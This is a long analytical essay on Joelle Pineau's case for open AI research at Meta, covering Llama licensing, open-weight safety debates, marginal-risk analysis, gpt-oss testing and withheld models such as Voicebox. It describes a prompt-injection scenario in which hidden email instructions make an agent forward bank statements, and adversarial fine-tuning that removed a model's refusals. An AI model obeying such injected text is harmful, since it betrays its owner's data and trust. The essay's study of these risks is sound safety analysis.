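Pineau argued that licences should change for AI models because of liability. "AI models are different from software because there are more risks involved," she said. Ordinary software licences, open or proprietary, limit what each side can claim from the other and give users very little protection if someone sues over copyright. This may be adequate for a conventional program, since its authors usually know where their code came from. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of other people's writing.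 If a company uses Llama 2 to write advertisements and one closely copies a published poem, the poet may sue, and the company cannot easily check for this in advance. Pineau added that she was not a lawyer and deferred to lawyers on this.

The OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, partly agreed. He told The Verge that people "definitely have to rethink licenses" to address copyright and permissions in AI models, while keeping many open-source principles. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Open source isn't ready for generative AI*, also argued that the traditional licences were becoming outdated, and noted that they already fitted cloud services badly.

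But Pineau's argument does not justify the conditions that people objected to. The limit of 700 million users and the ban on training competing models protect Meta, as her remark about business costs suggests, and not a user who faces a copyright claim. The acceptable-use policy is more plausibly a response to the risks of AI, though Meta can hardly enforce it against someone who runs the model privately.

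Other developers had also released models under conventional licences. It's FOSS's *Open Source Definition for AI Models Need a Change* cites EleutherAI and a version of Falcon as examples. Red Hat lists models from IBM and the French company Mistral under the Apache licence, which does not restrict commercial use. These examples show that a company can release a language model under a conventional licence, but not that the licence deals well with the copyright risks Pineau described.

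### Could an outsider reproduce Llama 2?

Pineau's strict sense of "open source" depends less on the licence than on the data and the training code, and Llama 2 fails that test more clearly than the first LLaMA does.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues listed the sources of the first model's training text and explained how they had filtered each one and removed duplicates. Two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15 per cent from C4, a cleaned collection of web text. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer website. Meta did not release the assembled text, but One AI Thing reported that outsiders led by the company Together followed the published method to produce RedPajama, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. RedPajama was close to the original 1.4 trillion tokens but not identical, so training a model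 on it would test whether the result was replicable, not strictly whether it was reproducible.

Nobody could do the same for Llama 2. Meta reported only that the training text came from public sources, that none of it came from Meta's products or services, that it had tried to remove sites containing a lot of personal information, and that it had repeated the most factual sources more often. It did not name those sources or state how often it repeated them. Readers could not tell whether a particular book or website was in the training text. Pineau's point about copyright suggests one possible reason, since a company that lists the books it used gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Meta may also have wanted to keep the details of its training data from competitors.

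The Llama 2 paper is much better on other points on Pineau's checklist. It gives the learning rates, the other main training settings and the computing time, and explains the fine-tuning in detail. Meta released code for running the model, but not the training code or the human judgements used to fine-tune the chatbot. It also published no equivalent of OPT's logbook.

Cost would have stopped most people from training the model themselves anyway. The 70-billion-parameter version took 1.7 million processor-hours, so a university with 100 of the same processors would need almost two years to train it once. Like the OPT team, Touvron, Martin and colleagues presented the release as a way to spare others that expense and the resulting emissions.

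People with the weights could still check how well the finished model performed. Meta had tested it with internal software, so an outsider might get slightly different scores. The Llama 2 paper compared the model with two open rivals, using the better of each rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. Pineau had asked in 2018 whether researchers had enough reason to treat baselines fairly, and on this point the Llama 2 team did so.

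In October 2024 the OSI published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to let people use, study, change and share the system for any purpose, and to release the weights and the code used to train and run it. Developers need not release the training data, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some supporters of open source thought this too lenient because it accepts a description in place of the data. Llama 2 would still fail, because its licence restricts use and Meta neither released the training code nor described the data in enough detail. Meta kept the data secret and retained the user limit with Llama 3 in 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

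## The dispute over whether open weights make AI safer, 2023 onward

Open-source developers complained that Llama 2 was not open enough, but other people thought Meta should never have released its weights. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that it stop publishing model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, said Meta could not recall a model's weights if the model proved unsafe, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). She wanted governments to regulate AI as they do medicines and airliners, so that it would be safe before its release. Others thought an open approach was the only way to ensure trust in AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

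Pineau argues that releasing models makes AI safer, and she has given several reasons. Outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss, and researchers work more carefully when they expect to publish. Some harms appear only when many people use a system. A world with many different models is also harder to attack than one that relies on a few. Each claim needs its own evidence, and even if all of them are true, misuse of released models could still do more harm than the releases prevent.

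### Finding a fault and fixing it

Pineau described the value of outside scrutiny in a 2024 podcast interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research*. She said researchers at universities and start-ups took Meta's models, sometimes found flaws in them, and reported back quickly. Others had contributed ways to reduce safety risks, new data for testing, and tricks for faster training. Pineau agreed when co-host Sam Ransbotham compared this with computer security, where anyone can design a system they cannot break themselves, and the harder question is whether someone else can.

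The comparison with security is open to challenge. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that publishing the source code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but they expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models become more capable. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending users a new version. Because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights at once, its developer may have to retrain it to fix a flaw, then check that the retraining has not caused other problems.

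Even a good fix may not reach copies people have already downloaded. For example, a researcher might find a prompt that makes an open model write convincing fake bank letters, and the developer might release a corrected version a month later. A business that uses the model for customer service may never install the new version, and a fraudster will keep the old one. Seger and colleagues add that people with the weights can remove working safeguards, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

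In 2024 Pineau described how outside scrutiny benefits later models, but she has not claimed that it repairs the copies already in circulation. She said Meta often released research models early, so that by the time a model reached a product it was much better than the first version. She said Meta did not necessarily release the models running in its products, because that "would open us up, I think, to undue attacks".

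This is a sensible precaution, but it implies that having the weights can help an attacker, and it protects only Meta. In the same interview, Pineau said that thousands of people had built models derived from Llama. A start-up that builds a service on one of these models faces the risk that Meta avoids, because an attacker can download the underlying model and practise on it in private.

### Auditors without the weights

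Some critics of open release still want outsiders to have access to models. Seger and colleagues suggest that the developers of highly capable models could give researchers and auditors special access without releasing the weights. For example, on the developer's computers, a university team might test a version without the usual filters or study how the network reacts to a prompt. Developers could also release a model in stages and give the public a say in decisions about it. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements also have shortcomings.

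Special access could provide much of the scrutiny Pineau wants, as long as developers admit people who may embarrass them. In 2023 she said that Meta could fall back on a small circle of academic partners if the risks grew. But some research needs the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Pineau wrote with 24 co-authors, points out that experiments on hosted models are difficult to repeat and that safety filters can make a study impossible. One team that used language models to simulate human behaviour needed them to produce toxic speech, because some people speak that way.

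Someone with a model's weights can change how it behaves, while an auditor without them can only report that it behaves badly. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a benefit of open models, because it lets more people decide what behaviour is acceptable. Pineau made a similar argument when she defended OPT-175B in 2022. The same ability to change a model creates a risk of misuse, because fraudsters can adapt it for fraud.

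Seger and colleagues had a narrower objection than the protesters. They thought open release had brought large net benefits so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They warned about the more capable models they expected soon, some of which they thought developers should not release openly, at least at first. In 2024 Pineau said that laboratories, governments and the public needed to discuss how to handle the largest and most capable models, but she left open whether developers should release them.

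### "Early and often"

In an early 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, Pineau argued for early release, using an example that was only days old. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks for its owner, such as answering email, booking flights and managing a calendar. It runs on the owner's computer and needs access to their files and accounts. Pineau had spent the weekend looking into it and had seen a figure of 150,000 agents. She told listeners to take her first impressions "with a great grain of salt".

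Pineau was concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, instructions hidden in an email might make the agent forward its owner's bank statements to a stranger. She thought that people would probably find many such weaknesses in OpenClaw, and that the sooner they did, the sooner developers could build defences. She said that however much red teaming a company does in-house, it learns how people will misuse a system only when very many of them have it. She gave this as one reason she had long favoured "open sourcing early and often".

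Rare harms are more likely to appear when more people use a model. If a harmful kind of exchange occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a red team of 50 people who each hold 100 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. If a million members of the public each hold one conversation, it will happen about ten times. Real red teams do better because they deliberately look for harmful exchanges, but they can look only for the kinds they have thought of.

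However, each of those ten conversations might harm a real person. That may be an acceptable way to learn that a model gives rude replies, but it is much less acceptable if an agent empties somebody's bank account, and it would be a very bad way to learn that a model can help people make a weapon. Pineau's argument is therefore most persuasive for small, reversible harms and least persuasive for rare, very large ones.

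Whether releasing weights makes a model safer also depends on the developer finding out what happened when people used it. Meta learned from BlenderBot 3's users because it ran the website and could study their conversations. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally lack such feedback and logs, so a developer may learn more from a hosted service with as many users.

OpenClaw is also a favourable example for Pineau because the victim of a prompt injection is usually the agent's owner, who has every reason to install a fix. Open-source software has a long record of handling this kind of problem. But when somebody uses an open-weight model to defraud other people, the user is the attacker and has no interest in a safer version. Learning early that a model is useful for fraud helps banks and police prepare, but it does not stop the fraudster.

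Pineau was even more interested in what happens when agents meet. She said developers usually build an agent as if it would be the only one in a static world, but the OpenClaw agents had started negotiating with one another and trying to pass on their work. She compared them with self-driving cars. The problem that proved hard in practice was a group of cars stuck circling in a car park because each was reacting to the others. For years, people had worried instead about the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whom to harm in an unavoidable accident.

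The cars are good evidence that people can worry about the wrong thing until they see a system in use. Pineau called the network of OpenClaw agents a "sandbox", which to programmers normally means an isolated place to test software safely. But these agents had access to real accounts, which is why the podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, had decided not to install the program. It would be safer to give thousands of agents invented accounts, and researchers could still learn something about how they interact, but this would leave out the inventive strangers who matter so much to Pineau's argument.

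Her advice in 2026 is also in some tension with what she told The Verge in October 2023. She said then that when her team did not know what harm a piece of research could do, it was careful to release it only to a smaller group. In 2026 she treated the same uncertainty as a reason to release widely and learn. A developer could do both by starting with a small group and widening it. But if some harms appear only at scale, releasing to a small group will not reveal them, and the developer eventually has to release the model to everyone without knowing what will happen. Pineau does not appear to have said how to judge when to do that.

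### Which dangers to plan for

The risk a developer should accept in order to learn depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Seger and colleagues were most concerned about extreme risks, which they defined as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their examples included a model that helps people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

Pineau has said little about these dangers in public. In the 2024 interview, Ransbotham asked whether she believed AI models would take over everything and threaten humanity's existence. She replied that she did not spend much time planning for that, because many of the scenarios were too abstract for rigorous science or good policy. She preferred to measure harms current models were already causing, such as facial-detection systems that work badly for some groups and language models that serve English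 speakers best. Her answer addressed the scenario in the question but not the kind of misuse that worried Seger and colleagues, such as using a model to help make a weapon, which can happen without an AI takeover.

LeCun, her colleague at Meta, dismissed the larger fears more bluntly, calling the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous" in an interview with TIME. Elmore said in 2023 that LeCun was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, even AI with human or superhuman abilities. The protest announcement described Meta as trusting that good people's AI would defeat bad people's AI. This was an opponent's account of his position, but the underlying idea is serious. If defenders have models as good as the attackers' and more computing power, they may find and close weaknesses first. This reasoning applies better to computer security, where both sides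 search the same software, than to biology, where hospitals would still have to wait for a vaccine even if defenders had a better model.

LeCun was still making the case in 2026, when he gave a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and summarised one of LeCun's points as a claim that fears about AI are overblown, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source competitors. Some companies may well have that motive, but a company can also profit from a correct warning, so the motive does not settle whether open weights are dangerous. These are LeCun's arguments, and the fact that he and Pineau led the same laboratory does not show that she shares them.

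### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues answered the critics more fully than Pineau has in any interview. She shares responsibility for the argument as a co-author, but nobody outside the group can say which parts are hers.

They argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to a danger that already exists. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if the same description is on Wikipedia. An open model can also be compared with a closed one, whose safeguards sometimes fail too. They propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. The table shows how they applied these steps to sexual images that people make by altering pictures of others without consent. The models involved generate images, but an analyst could take the same steps for a language model.

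| Step | What the analyst works out | Altered sexual images, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | Already serious: people used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
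| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | A lot: people can fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, then share it with others who have no expertise |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone or laptop, but authorities and platforms can act against specialised models and the images |
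| 6. Uncertainty | What the analysis assumes | Images may move to anonymous or encrypted services, and people will keep misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here and that defending against it looked hard. Pineau, a co-author, thus acknowledged at least one clear case of harm from open models.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches other software for security weaknesses. Attackers had used such tools for years without AI, and in February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had automated the search with an open model. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. But the conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and keep their advantage as models improved. Critics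 dispute those assumptions, and a judgement about the models of early 2024 is weak evidence about the far more capable ones that followed.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They assessed one of the seven, by Seger and colleagues, on its treatment of cyberattacks. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk to society.

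The two groups differ mainly over whether developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it or critics must show that it is harmful. If a developer could undo a mistaken release, it could reasonably publish first and wait for evidence of harm. Both groups accept that open release is irreversible, as Kapoor and colleagues themselves say, so a critic may reasonably ask for evidence of safety beforehand. But requiring certainty about safety would stop every release, including many that do a lot of good and almost no harm.

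They acknowledge that their six steps cannot settle whether to release a particular model, because the steps do not weigh its benefits against its risks. The steps also leave out harms that nobody has thought of yet, because an analyst can estimate marginal risk only for a known threat. This omission is awkward for Pineau, who expects early release to reveal such harms.

### Ten organisations and one attack

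Pineau gave another reason for openness on an Amii podcast in October 2025. She warned of algorithmic monoculture, in which many people depend on the same few models and so share their weaknesses. If all agents are very similar, she said, they will all be vulnerable to "the same viruses and the same ways to manipulate them". In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), she had predicted that the future would contain "numerous and diverse populations of AIs" rather than a single dominant one.

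Suppose ten hospitals each use a language model to sort incoming messages. An attacker sends all ten the same malicious message, which has a 10 per cent chance of disabling any given model. The hospitals could all use one model in the same way, or each could use a different model whose weaknesses are unrelated to the others'.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals disabled | 1 | 1 |
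| Chance that at least one is disabled | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten are disabled | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

The average damage is the same whether the hospitals use independent models or share one. With independent models, attacks disable at least one hospital far more often, but the others can nearly always take over the work. With a shared model, one attack in ten disables every hospital at once and the rest do nothing. Most people would prefer independent models, because ten hospitals failing together is much worse than ten failing on different days.

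Real models are not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Suppose half of the 10 per cent risk comes from a weakness that every model shares. The chance that all ten hospitals fail together is then about 5 per cent, which is half the risk for a single model but 500 million times the risk for ten independent ones. Variety helps much less if the models differ only superficially.

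Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the danger of monoculture with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created huge security risks because so many computers relied on similar processors from a few designers. For language models, they report only a conjecture by researchers that a monoculture would make systems fail together.

A harder question for Pineau is whether open weights reduce monoculture. Ten hospitals that all build on Llama have a monoculture, even though each can inspect the weights, while ten that buy closed models from ten companies have variety without any openness. A weakness in the original model may survive in the thousands of derivatives that Pineau praised in 2024. If the hospitals all used the same hosted model, its owner could repair it for everyone, but with Llama each hospital would have to install a new version itself.

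Kapoor and colleagues reply that people can customise open models more easily, which may make the models' behaviour more varied. Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, but whether it removes a deep weakness probably depends on the weakness and on how much the training alters the model. Pineau does not appear to have addressed this objection.

Open release could even reduce the number of separately trained models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. An organisation that can download them for free has less reason to spend that money. Openness may still help by keeping small companies in business and giving customers an alternative to a handful of hosted services. But Pineau's argument supports having many models with different origins, which publishing the weights of one popular model does not guarantee.

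### Testing a model as an attacker would

After the LLaMA leak, Pineau claimed that planning to publish makes researchers more careful, and this became a regular part of her case for openness. In October 2023 she told The Verge that openness "drives us not to release anything that isn't very safe". She repeated the point in her post for FAIR's tenth anniversary and in the 2024 interview, where she attributed this care to the prospect of public scrutiny.

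She was well placed to see this, but she also led the laboratory she was praising, which had released Galactica a year before. Outside evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. The Verge cited a Stanford report that found that none of the leading companies disclosed enough about their models' risks. Neither finding shows whether planning to publish made anyone more careful.

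Careful work on a model may also miss the main danger if attackers can change the model afterwards. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had long kept its leading models closed, released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual way of testing such models, citing papers from Google and Meta. Developers had measured how often a model refused dangerous requests, but they had tested only the version they were about to publish, and a determined attacker would use an altered one.

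The OpenAI team took the role of an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems. They found they could reduce the model's refusals to almost nothing without making it less capable, which confirms what critics of open weights had long said about safeguards.

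The team compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, towards making a known biological threat. For comparison they used o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The strengthened gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

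In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the strengthened model performed on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High threshold.

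The prospect of open release led to demanding tests that outsiders could read about, which gives Pineau's claim about care some support. Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what the model would add to existing dangers, because it could do so little after publishing the weights. But OpenAI took this care because it accepted the critics' point that a release is permanent, whereas Pineau had stressed the effect of having strangers inspect one's work.

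The results are reassuring about gpt-oss, with some reservations. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it brought in SecureBio for part of the work. Most of the biology tests were written questions, and a good score on those does not guarantee success in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues also did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. gpt-oss therefore probably added less risk than their comparison suggests, but the existing risk was higher. Attackers can also apply techniques invented later to the same weights, and no test in 2025 could cover those.

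Comparing a new model with existing ones has a further weakness when many developers do it in turn. Suppose each new open model is 3 per cent more capable than the best existing one at some dangerous task. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet after 24 releases the capability has doubled. OpenAI partly guarded against this by also using a fixed threshold. By then it was treating its hosted system ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so in practice it distinguished between a model it would release as weights and one it offered only with controls. Pineau does not appear to have made such a distinction.

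Developers could release weights with less worry if the model had never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a modest version of this by filtering hazardous biological text out of the training data and cutting several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data, and found that the two scored about the same on biology once neither refused to answer. The filtering had not made gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology, though the team also thought an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training it on more biological text. The result does not rule out stricter filtering, since halving some of the data is much milder than removing it all. But OpenAI could not rely on this filter to answer the objection that developers cannot take back released weights.

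## What Meta's research lab withheld, and what Pineau asks developers to disclose, 2023–2025

Developers can choose not to release a model that they could not recall later. While Pineau led all of FAIR, the lab withheld the speech generator Voicebox in June 2023 and the image-generating part of a model called Chameleon a year later. In September 2024, she suggested that the law could require developers to disclose what went into their models, much as food companies list ingredients on packets.

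### A voice from two seconds of sound

FAIR trained Voicebox on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages. It learned to predict a missing stretch of each recording from the surrounding sound and the written words. An editor could use it to replace a word drowned out by a barking dog. From two seconds of a person's voice, it could also read a new text in that voice, even in a language the person did not speak. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) reported a word error rate, a measure of how intelligible speech is, of 1.9 per cent for Voicebox and 5.9 per cent for Microsoft's VALL-E.

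Meta withheld the Voicebox model and its code, citing "the potential risks of misuse". It named no specific harm, as The Independent noted, though others had warned of fake news footage and scam calls in copied voices. The Stack gave the example of a criminal who imitates a chief executive to trick an employee. Meta did publish audio samples and a paper describing the method and a classifier for telling Voicebox's speech from real recordings.

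Another well-equipped laboratory could use the paper to build its own version of Voicebox and test the method, but it could not check Meta's model. Few fraudsters could have built their own version. Microsoft had not released its rival model, VALL-E, either (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so making Voicebox free to download would have added more to the existing danger than if VALL-E had already been public. The announcement came ten days after two senators criticised Meta's handling of LLaMA, but Meta did not connect the two events.

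Pineau was more specific a year later, in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*. She described an unreleased FAIR model that could mimic a person's voice "to the point that it is misleading", and said there were no tools to tell such speech from a genuine recording. The article does not name the model, but it sounds like Voicebox. Her statement is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim in 2023 to have built a "highly effective classifier" for this purpose, and she did not explain the difference. Perhaps the classifier worked only on unaltered output, and somebody with the weights could have changed the model until the classifier failed.

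In June 2024 Meta released AudioSeal, which watermarks generated speech by hiding a signal in it that a program can detect later. It can find a few seconds of generated speech within a longer recording. But Pineau told Computer Weekly that audio watermarks were not yet mature enough for her to release the voice model. Even a perfect watermark might not have been enough, because anyone with the code can delete the watermarking step if it runs after the speech is generated.

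A watermark is more useful when the company runs the generator itself, as Meta did with Audiobox, the successor to Voicebox. Meta opened a public demonstration in December 2023, watermarked the speech and invited researchers to apply for grants to study the model's safety, according to Meta (2023). Outsiders could test the system without being able to copy it, which is close to what critics of open weights recommend. The demonstration had closed by February 2026.

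Detecting a fake also depends on where people encounter it. In Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16* (2024), a podcast recorded that April, Pineau said that Meta's tools for spotting false images often use information about how an image spreads as well as the image itself. She wanted the whole industry to agree on how to label media altered with AI. Both measures would help on Facebook, but someone who answers a scam call sees no label and doesn't know where the voice came from.

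### Chameleon without pictures

Chameleon converted both images and text into tokens, so a single network could read and write any mixture of the two. On 18 June 2024 Meta released versions with 7 and 34 billion weights, for research only. These versions accepted images but answered only in text, and Meta said it was not releasing the image generator "at this time" (Meta, 2024).

Pineau told Computer Weekly that her team had decided this after a risk analysis, because it considered the safety measures for generated images "not mature enough". Neither she nor Meta specified the harm they feared. They may have meant the altered sexual images discussed earlier, since a position paper Pineau co-wrote that February found that open image models considerably increased this danger.

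Meta hoped researchers would use the released versions to find new ways to detect and reduce harm. They could study how Chameleon responded to a disturbing image, for instance, but not how to stop it from generating one. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it had disabled image generation. If the released weights still held much of what the network had learned about generating images, someone might have restored the ability by fine-tuning.

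### Where was the line?

Pineau told Computer Weekly that a model should be open when safeguards ensure that it does not cause undue risk. This standard explains Meta's decisions about Voicebox and Chameleon, but it does not easily explain the Llama releases. The first LLaMA was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and anyone could download a version of Llama 2 that lacked this training. If those releases met her standard, she must have thought the risk from a language model was acceptable with few or no safeguards.

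There is a reasonable case for treating language models and voice generators differently. Princeton Engineering (2024) argued that open image and voice generators had already proved significantly riskier than closed ones, but that open language models had not. The senators had complained that LLaMA would write a note from a son asking for money. A fraudster can easily write that note himself, but he would need something like Voicebox to read it aloud in the son's voice.

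Meta's other decisions in June 2024 roughly fit this distinction. On the day it withheld Chameleon's image generation, it promised to release the weights of a music generator, which is less useful for impersonating people. But neither Meta nor Pineau appears to have published such a rule. Meta may not have had one rule for all its models, because a different team developed Llama 2 and 3, as Pineau told Computer Weekly.

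### A list of ingredients

Pineau proposed labelling for AI in an interview with The Canadian Press, which CP24 published on 30 September 2024 as *AI companies could be more transparent to help users make informed choices*. She said a list of ingredients lets shoppers decide for themselves whether to eat something, but in AI she saw "a rather paternalistic approach", in which somebody else decides what everyone should or should not do. She suggested that legislation could require developers to document the information they used to build a model, what the model can do and perhaps some results of their risk assessments. She said many companies already did this work but did not publish it.

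Pineau said she did not yet have "a very prescriptive point of view" on what developers should document, and called documentation a first step. She expected its main readers to be governments, companies and start-ups, which are responsible for how they use AI.

Suppose a Montreal hospital wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes in English and French. An invented label with Pineau's three kinds of information might look like this.

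| Entry on the label | What the hospital learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training text: public web pages and licensed medical journals up to June 2024; 90% English, 4% French | The model has seen little French and nothing written since June 2024 | Whether the training text included the notes later used to test the model |
| Capabilities: 95% of summaries correct in a test on 1,000 doctors' notes | The developer tested the right task | Whether those notes resemble its own, and how strictly the developer marked the summaries |
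| Risk assessment: 2% of summaries contained an invented fact | Staff must check summaries against the notes | Which summaries will be wrong, and whether the rate will change with the next version |

The hospital could use this label to reject an unsuitable model and to ask a salesman better questions. But the comparison with food works poorly for the first line, because nobody can predict from a list of websites how well a model will summarise a note, whereas someone with a nut allergy knows what to do about the word "peanuts". The test results are more useful to a buyer than that list, though the hospital would still need a trial on its own notes. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) makes the similar point that buyers who cannot see how a developer trained a model have to rely more on testing it as they install it and on monitoring it afterwards.

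Much would depend on how much detail developers had to give, which Pineau left open. For Llama 2, Meta could have filled in the first line with the phrase it used, "a new mix of publicly available online data". That would be true, but the hospital would learn almost nothing from it. Somebody would also have to check the entries, since even researchers gave some wrong answers on the NeurIPS checklist, and a company with a product to sell has more reason to make itself look good.

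Food shoppers also rely on rules that bar shops from selling contaminated meat, even if it is honestly labeled, so supermarkets don't leave every decision to the customer. A label also helps only the person who chooses the product. The victim of a scam call did not choose the voice generator, so Meta could reasonably decide for everyone that Voicebox should not be available to download.

Pineau expected a common standard to build trust and push companies "to do the right work", because they would know that others would examine it. She also expected it to help them find their mistakes before a model reached a product. She had made both arguments for releasing models, but a label requires much less of a company, which can publish one while keeping the weights secret.

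Outsiders would find fewer faults in a model if they had only a label describing it than if they could run it. Someone at the company would also have to listen to them. In April 2024 Pineau told the Washington AI Network that people had built some 19,000 models on Llama 2. Meta could not follow up with all of them, and the way it chose which improvements to bring into its own models was still "a little bit ad hoc". If Meta struggled to learn from people already working on its model, publishing more information would not by itself speed up corrections.

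### Who thinks to ask

The 95 per cent on the hospital's label could hide a much higher error rate on French notes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test notes were in English and 100 in French, and the model summarised 873 of the English notes and 77 of the French ones correctly. It got 950 right overall, but it failed on 3 per cent of the English notes and 23 per cent of the French ones. A French-speaking patient could not tell this from the label.

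Pineau used the same figure when she discussed bias with MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024. She said developers see 95 per cent overall and consider a model ready without checking how it performs for each group. She blamed bias on this way of deploying models, but also on the training and the data, which reflect an unfair society. Training tends to make the bias worse because a program that minimises its total error does well by predicting what is typical, and makes larger errors on unusual cases.

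Developers can correct for some of this by rebalancing the data or changing the algorithm, but they first have to decide what result they want. Pineau's example was a request for a picture of an engineer, which should not always produce a man. She also said that some well-meant corrections had recently gone badly wrong. Society has often not agreed on how varied such pictures should be, particularly where the profession itself is unbalanced. Researchers can measure the difference between two groups, but they cannot determine from that measurement how much difference people should accept.

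Somebody also has to think of measuring it, a lesson Pineau drew from her student job on the helicopter speech recogniser. She asked whether the recogniser worked for women and ended up testing it herself. She told Masters of Scale that having someone in the room to ask made the difference. She thinks people from different backgrounds will build much the same speech recogniser but "will ask different questions", which sends the research in other directions.

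The story shows how a team can overlook an obvious test. It is weaker evidence that a diverse team will reliably catch such gaps, since a woman on the project might not have raised the question and a man could have. A rule requiring developers to report results for each group would not depend on who was on the team. But someone would still have to choose the groups, and a team with no French speakers might not think to test French. Pineau's two remedies, diverse teams and reporting by group, therefore work better together.

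Along with Chameleon, Meta announced DIG In, a set of indicators for detecting differences in how well image generators depict different parts of the world. FAIR also collected more than 65,000 judgements of such images from people in several regions. FAIR found that people judged whether a picture represented a place by particular details rather than the whole image, so a single score could miss what bothered them.

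Meta also advised the outside group that built PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. PRISM records who the participants were and which answers they preferred. The researchers concluded that it matters which people's preferences a developer uses to train a model. This supports Pineau's view of diverse teams but also suggests a limit, because even a varied group of engineers is a small and unusual sample of a model's users.

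In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products. By Pineau's reasoning, this could have helped, because people who ask awkward questions would be present when others made decisions. But those people then worked for the managers whose products they were questioning.

### Meta's own score

Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much companies disclose. A developer gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as its data licences or the steps it took to leave out copyrighted material. The score measures disclosure, not quality, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, so a hospital could not use it to find the most accurate model.

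Meta's Llama 2 had the top score in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, though Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* judged the best scores, which ran from 47 to 54, unimpressive. Alongside Pineau's proposal, CP24 reported that Llama 2 scored 60 in May 2024, ahead of its best-known rivals, Anthropic's Claude 3 (51), OpenAI's GPT-4 (49) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (47). The average that year was 58, only two points below Llama 2's score.

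In the 2025 edition, published that December, Meta's score fell to 31 and the average to about 40, according to Stanford HAI. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter, which explains part of Meta's fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that, under the same criteria, four of the seven companies whose scores fell lost fewer than ten points, and two other companies improved. Meta had also prepared its own report for the researchers, so they had not simply failed to find what it had published.

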